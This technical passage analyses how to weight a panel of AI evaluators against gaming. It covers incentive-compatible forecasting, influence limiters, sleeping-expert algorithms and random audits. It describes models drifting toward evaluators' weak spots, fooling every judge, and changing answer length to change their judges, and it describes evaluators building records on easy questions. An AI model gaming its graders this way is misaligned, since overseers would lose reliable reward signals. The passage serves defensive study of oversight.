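Even a proper rule may not keep forecasters honest when they care about their share of the total weight. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one forecaster believes an event has a 50% chance and all the others report 0%. If the event happens, the others lose a lot of weight, so the first forecaster's remaining weight is a larger share of the total. The first forecaster can therefore raise their expected share by reporting more than 50%, which preserves more of their weight in that case. With three forecasters and a learning rate of 0.5, the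 best report is about 53%, so the distortion here is small.

Their solution changes forecaster i's share of the weight, π_i, according to how its loss compares with the weighted average loss:

new π_i = π_i × [1 − η(loss of i − average loss)].

Suppose two forecasters each have half the weight, their losses are 0.1 and 0.5, and η is 0.1. The average loss is 0.3, so the shares become 51% and 49%. Each forecaster's new share is a linear function of its own loss, so it can maximise its expected share only by minimising its expected loss. Under a proper scoring rule, it does that by reporting honestly. The algorithm's total loss exceeds the best forecaster's by at most 2√(T ln K), where T is the number of questions and K the number of forecasters. With ten forecasters and 10,000 questions, that is about 0.03 per question. On data from a FiveThirtyEight prediction contest, the algorithm did almost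 as well as a standard one that doesn't guarantee honesty.

This guarantee covers forecasters who think only about their weight on the next question. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) deals with those who plan further ahead. Freeman and colleagues also designed a version for systems that consult only one forecaster at a time, as when a developer picks one reward model per prompt. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) shows that this version's excess loss can grow as T^(2/3), while other honest algorithms keep the growth to about √T. The extra loss therefore comes from the particular algorithm, not from the requirement of honesty.

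An AI model with fixed parameters gets no obvious benefit from a higher weight and may have no information that it is being weighted. The incentive works mainly through developers. If a developer fine-tunes an evaluator to gain weight, or a company keeps whichever evaluators score best, the resulting evaluators will tend to report whatever the weighting rule rewards.

### How exposed is each kind of weighting?

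Concentrating weight on one evaluator makes drift more damaging. In the earlier example, evaluator C is right on 90% of code questions and decides all of them under local weighting. Suppose C's errors all come from one kind of program that makes up 10% of the code questions, and training raises that share to half. C, and therefore the panel, would then be right on only 50% of code questions. A majority vote of C, D and E would be right on 60% if D and E stayed at 60%. The old local weights do worse than a majority vote once C's accuracy on code falls below the earlier threshold of about 69%.

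| Problem | Equal weighting | Overall weighting | Local weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers drift towards weak spots | Exposed where a majority share a weakness | More exposed if one evaluator dominates | Most exposed on types that one evaluator decides |
| Evaluator builds a record on easy questions | Not exposed | Exposed across all types | Exposed only within a type, but with a shorter record |
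| Evaluator misreports to gain weight | Not exposed | Exposed if the rule rewards it | Exposed if the rule rewards it, and each answer moves the weight further |

In the last row, the difference arises because local records are shorter.

Equal weighting can also be gamed, because anyone who can add evaluators to the panel can add votes. In a separate simulation by Kerr and Cohen, sellers who offered the same goods through many accounts earned three to five times as much as other honest sellers, without cheating any buyers. A developer with five near-identical models on a panel would have a similar advantage. Evaluators also commonly share weaknesses. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak grader made about seven times as many exploitable mistakes as their strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly identical.

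### Secret questions, fixed types and caps

Keeping seed questions secret prevents developers from training evaluators on them. The questions also need to be replaced regularly, since they can leak or become familiar. Every new question needs a label, and outsiders can't check a record based on questions they haven't seen. Keeping the weighting rule secret helps less. When Kerr and Cohen had sellers use several strategies at once without knowing which reputation system they faced, the sellers earned far more than honest ones under all five systems.

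The model under evaluation can drift even when the seed questions are secret, because it learns from the rewards. One response is to vary what the evaluator checks, which *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes for graders that use lists of criteria. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), the method randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step so that the model never optimises for the same list twice. The drawback is that each reward reflects only part of what the developer wants.

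*Rubric Dropout* also measures drift in a way a panel could copy. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge from a different model family scores the same answers that the training judge scored. If the training judge is too lenient by a constant amount, the gap between the two scores stays the same. If the training judge's score rises while the stronger judge's falls, the model has probably learned to raise the training judge's score without improving its answers.

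The model being evaluated should also have no influence over which type its work is assigned to. Jury-on-Demand, the Wells Fargo system, chose evaluators partly by the length of the answer. That would be risky in training, because a model could change its judges by changing the length of its answer. Assigning the type from the prompt alone removes this risk, but then the panel can't adjust for evaluators that do worse on long answers.

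A cap on weights limits the damage from any one misleading record. With a cap of 1.5, the evaluator that got 48 of 50 right could no longer outvote two 70% evaluators, whose weights add up to 1.69. The cap amounts to assuming that no evaluator is right more than 82% of the time. It wouldn't affect code verdicts on the panel of C, D and E, because C's weight would still exceed the combined 0.81 of D and E. But four independent evaluators with 60% accuracy could outvote C with a combined weight of 1.62, even though C would still be more likely to be right. Caps also don't limit the combined weight of near-identical evaluators unless they apply to the whole group.

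Irving suggests a related protection for debate. One debater could overrule the human's answers on a small fraction of questions, so that a claim wins only if its argument holds up despite mistakes that nobody has located. It is hard to decide which distribution of questions to measure that fraction on, because natural questions can differ greatly from those that trained debaters ask.

### The influence limiter

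A fixed cap limits a proven evaluator as much as a new one. In 2007, Resnick and Sami introduced an alternative, the influence limiter, which raises each rater's limit as the rater proves useful (summarised in their *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, 2008). They designed it for sites that recommend books or films, where sellers might create fake accounts to praise their own products.

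Raters contribute one after another. Once the true answer is known, each rater gains credit if its rating moved the prediction closer to that answer and loses credit if its rating moved the prediction further away. A rater can damage the next prediction by at most its accumulated credit plus a small starting allowance, c/n. An attacker with n fake accounts can therefore do total damage of at most c.

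Suppose an AI evaluator starts with a limit of 0.01. The panel gives an answer a 60% chance of being correct, and the evaluator's verdict would raise that to 80%. If the answer is wrong, that change would increase the squared error by 0.28, from 0.36 to 0.64. The limiter allows an increase of only 0.01, so the panel moves to about 61%. If the answer proves correct, this smaller move has reduced the squared error by about 0.007, and the evaluator's limit rises by that amount. After eight such successes in a row, the limit would exceed 0.28 and the verdict would count in full.

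Easy questions earn little credit under this rule because the panel already gets them right. Moving a correct prediction from 95% to 99% reduces the squared error by only 0.0024, so an evaluator would need well over 100 such questions to earn a limit of 0.28. Like the contribution weights that worked well for human forecasters, the rule rewards evaluators for what they add to the group. But an evaluator could still earn credit on ordinary questions and lose it all on a few vital ones, unless the tester counts damage in proportion to each question's importance.

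However, the limiter makes the panel ignore useful information from new, honest evaluators. Resnick and Sami prove that the amount lost per honest rater is of order log(n/c), and that any method with the same protection must lose about that much in the worst case. If an attacker could create unlimited accounts, a robust system would have to ignore everyone. AI panels are less exposed to this problem because their operators can restrict who joins. The limiter also counts only a rating's immediate effect, so it may miss an attack that misleads later raters.

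### Guarantees for each type of question

Some algorithms keep adjusting the weights as results arrive, and their guarantees hold even if an adversary chooses the questions. *Using and combining predictors that specialize* (Freund et al., 1997) extended such algorithms to experts that judge only some questions. An expert is awake when it gives a prediction and asleep otherwise. For each question, the algorithm averages the awake experts' predictions in proportion to their weights. When the outcome arrives, it moves weight from the less accurate awake experts to the more accurate ones and leaves the sleeping experts' weights unchanged.

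For example, suppose four experts each have 25% of the weight and two are awake. One gives the actual outcome a probability of 80% and the other 40%, so the algorithm's prediction is 60%. The first expert's weight becomes 25% × 0.8/0.6, or 33.3%, and the second's becomes 16.7%. Together they still have 50%. A code specialist that makes a mistake on code therefore loses weight relative to other code specialists, and the weights of essay experts don't change.

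Blum and Lykouris (2019), in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, used this idea to protect groups of people from inaccurate predictions. Applied to a panel, their method would make several copies of each evaluator. One copy of C would wake only for code, another only for essays, and a third for every question. For each type g, the panel's average loss would then exceed that of the best single evaluator on that type by at most an amount of order

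√(log N/T_g),

where T_g is the number of questions of that type and N is the number of copies. With ten evaluators and 20 types, N is 210. Ignoring constants, the bound is about 0.02 for a type with 10,000 questions and 0.23 for one with 100, so it says little about rare types.

The guarantee covers overlapping types at the same time. A long Python program that queries a database can count as Python, as database code and as a long answer, and the tester doesn't have to decide which record matters most. The guarantee also holds even if future questions don't resemble past ones. If a model learns to exploit C on code, C's code copy loses weight as the mistakes are discovered.

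But the guarantee is relative to the best evaluator on the panel, which may not be good. If the model finds answers that fool every evaluator, the panel can meet the guarantee and still be wrong every time. The guarantee also applies to the ordinary error rate. Blum and Lykouris prove that when types overlap, no method can always match the best evaluator on every type if error is measured as the plain average of the missed-problem rate and the false-alarm rate.

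Sleeping-expert algorithms can also create a reason to hide evaluators. Blum and Lykouris show that a group can sometimes get better predictions by withholding predictors it knows about, so adding an evaluator to a panel might make the panel's verdicts worse on one type of question. Running a separate algorithm for every combination of types avoids this problem, but ten overlapping types can produce 1,024 combinations, most of them with very few questions.

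### Random audits

The influence limiter and the sleeping-expert algorithms both need true labels after the panel has given its verdicts, to determine whether each evaluator helped or misled the panel. Using the panel's own verdicts as labels would reward evaluators for agreeing with it, even on answers that fool every evaluator.

People therefore have to label some of the real cases, and random selection is the safest way to choose them. A random audit samples the questions that the trained system produces, as Irving's argument requires. Neither the model nor the evaluators can predict which cases people will check. If people label only the answers that the panel flags as bad, they will never see the bad answers that it passed.

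Blum and Lykouris work out how much audits add to the loss in theory. In one of their schemes, the tester divides T questions into blocks of T^(1/3) and labels one random question in each. A million questions would need 10,000 labels, one for each block of 100. If each label adds as much loss as a mistake, the best possible bound on the total excess loss is of order T^(2/3), compared with √T if labels add none. For a million questions, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

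This scheme protects rare types least. A type with 100,000 of the million questions would receive about 1,000 labels, while one with 1,000 questions would receive about ten. The bound on excess loss per question is ten times larger for the rare type. Testers can audit rare or important types more often, as long as they choose questions at random within each type and correct for the different rates when they calculate overall figures. Ten labels a year are too few to set a reliable local weight, whatever the algorithm, so a low cap or a human decision is safer for such types.
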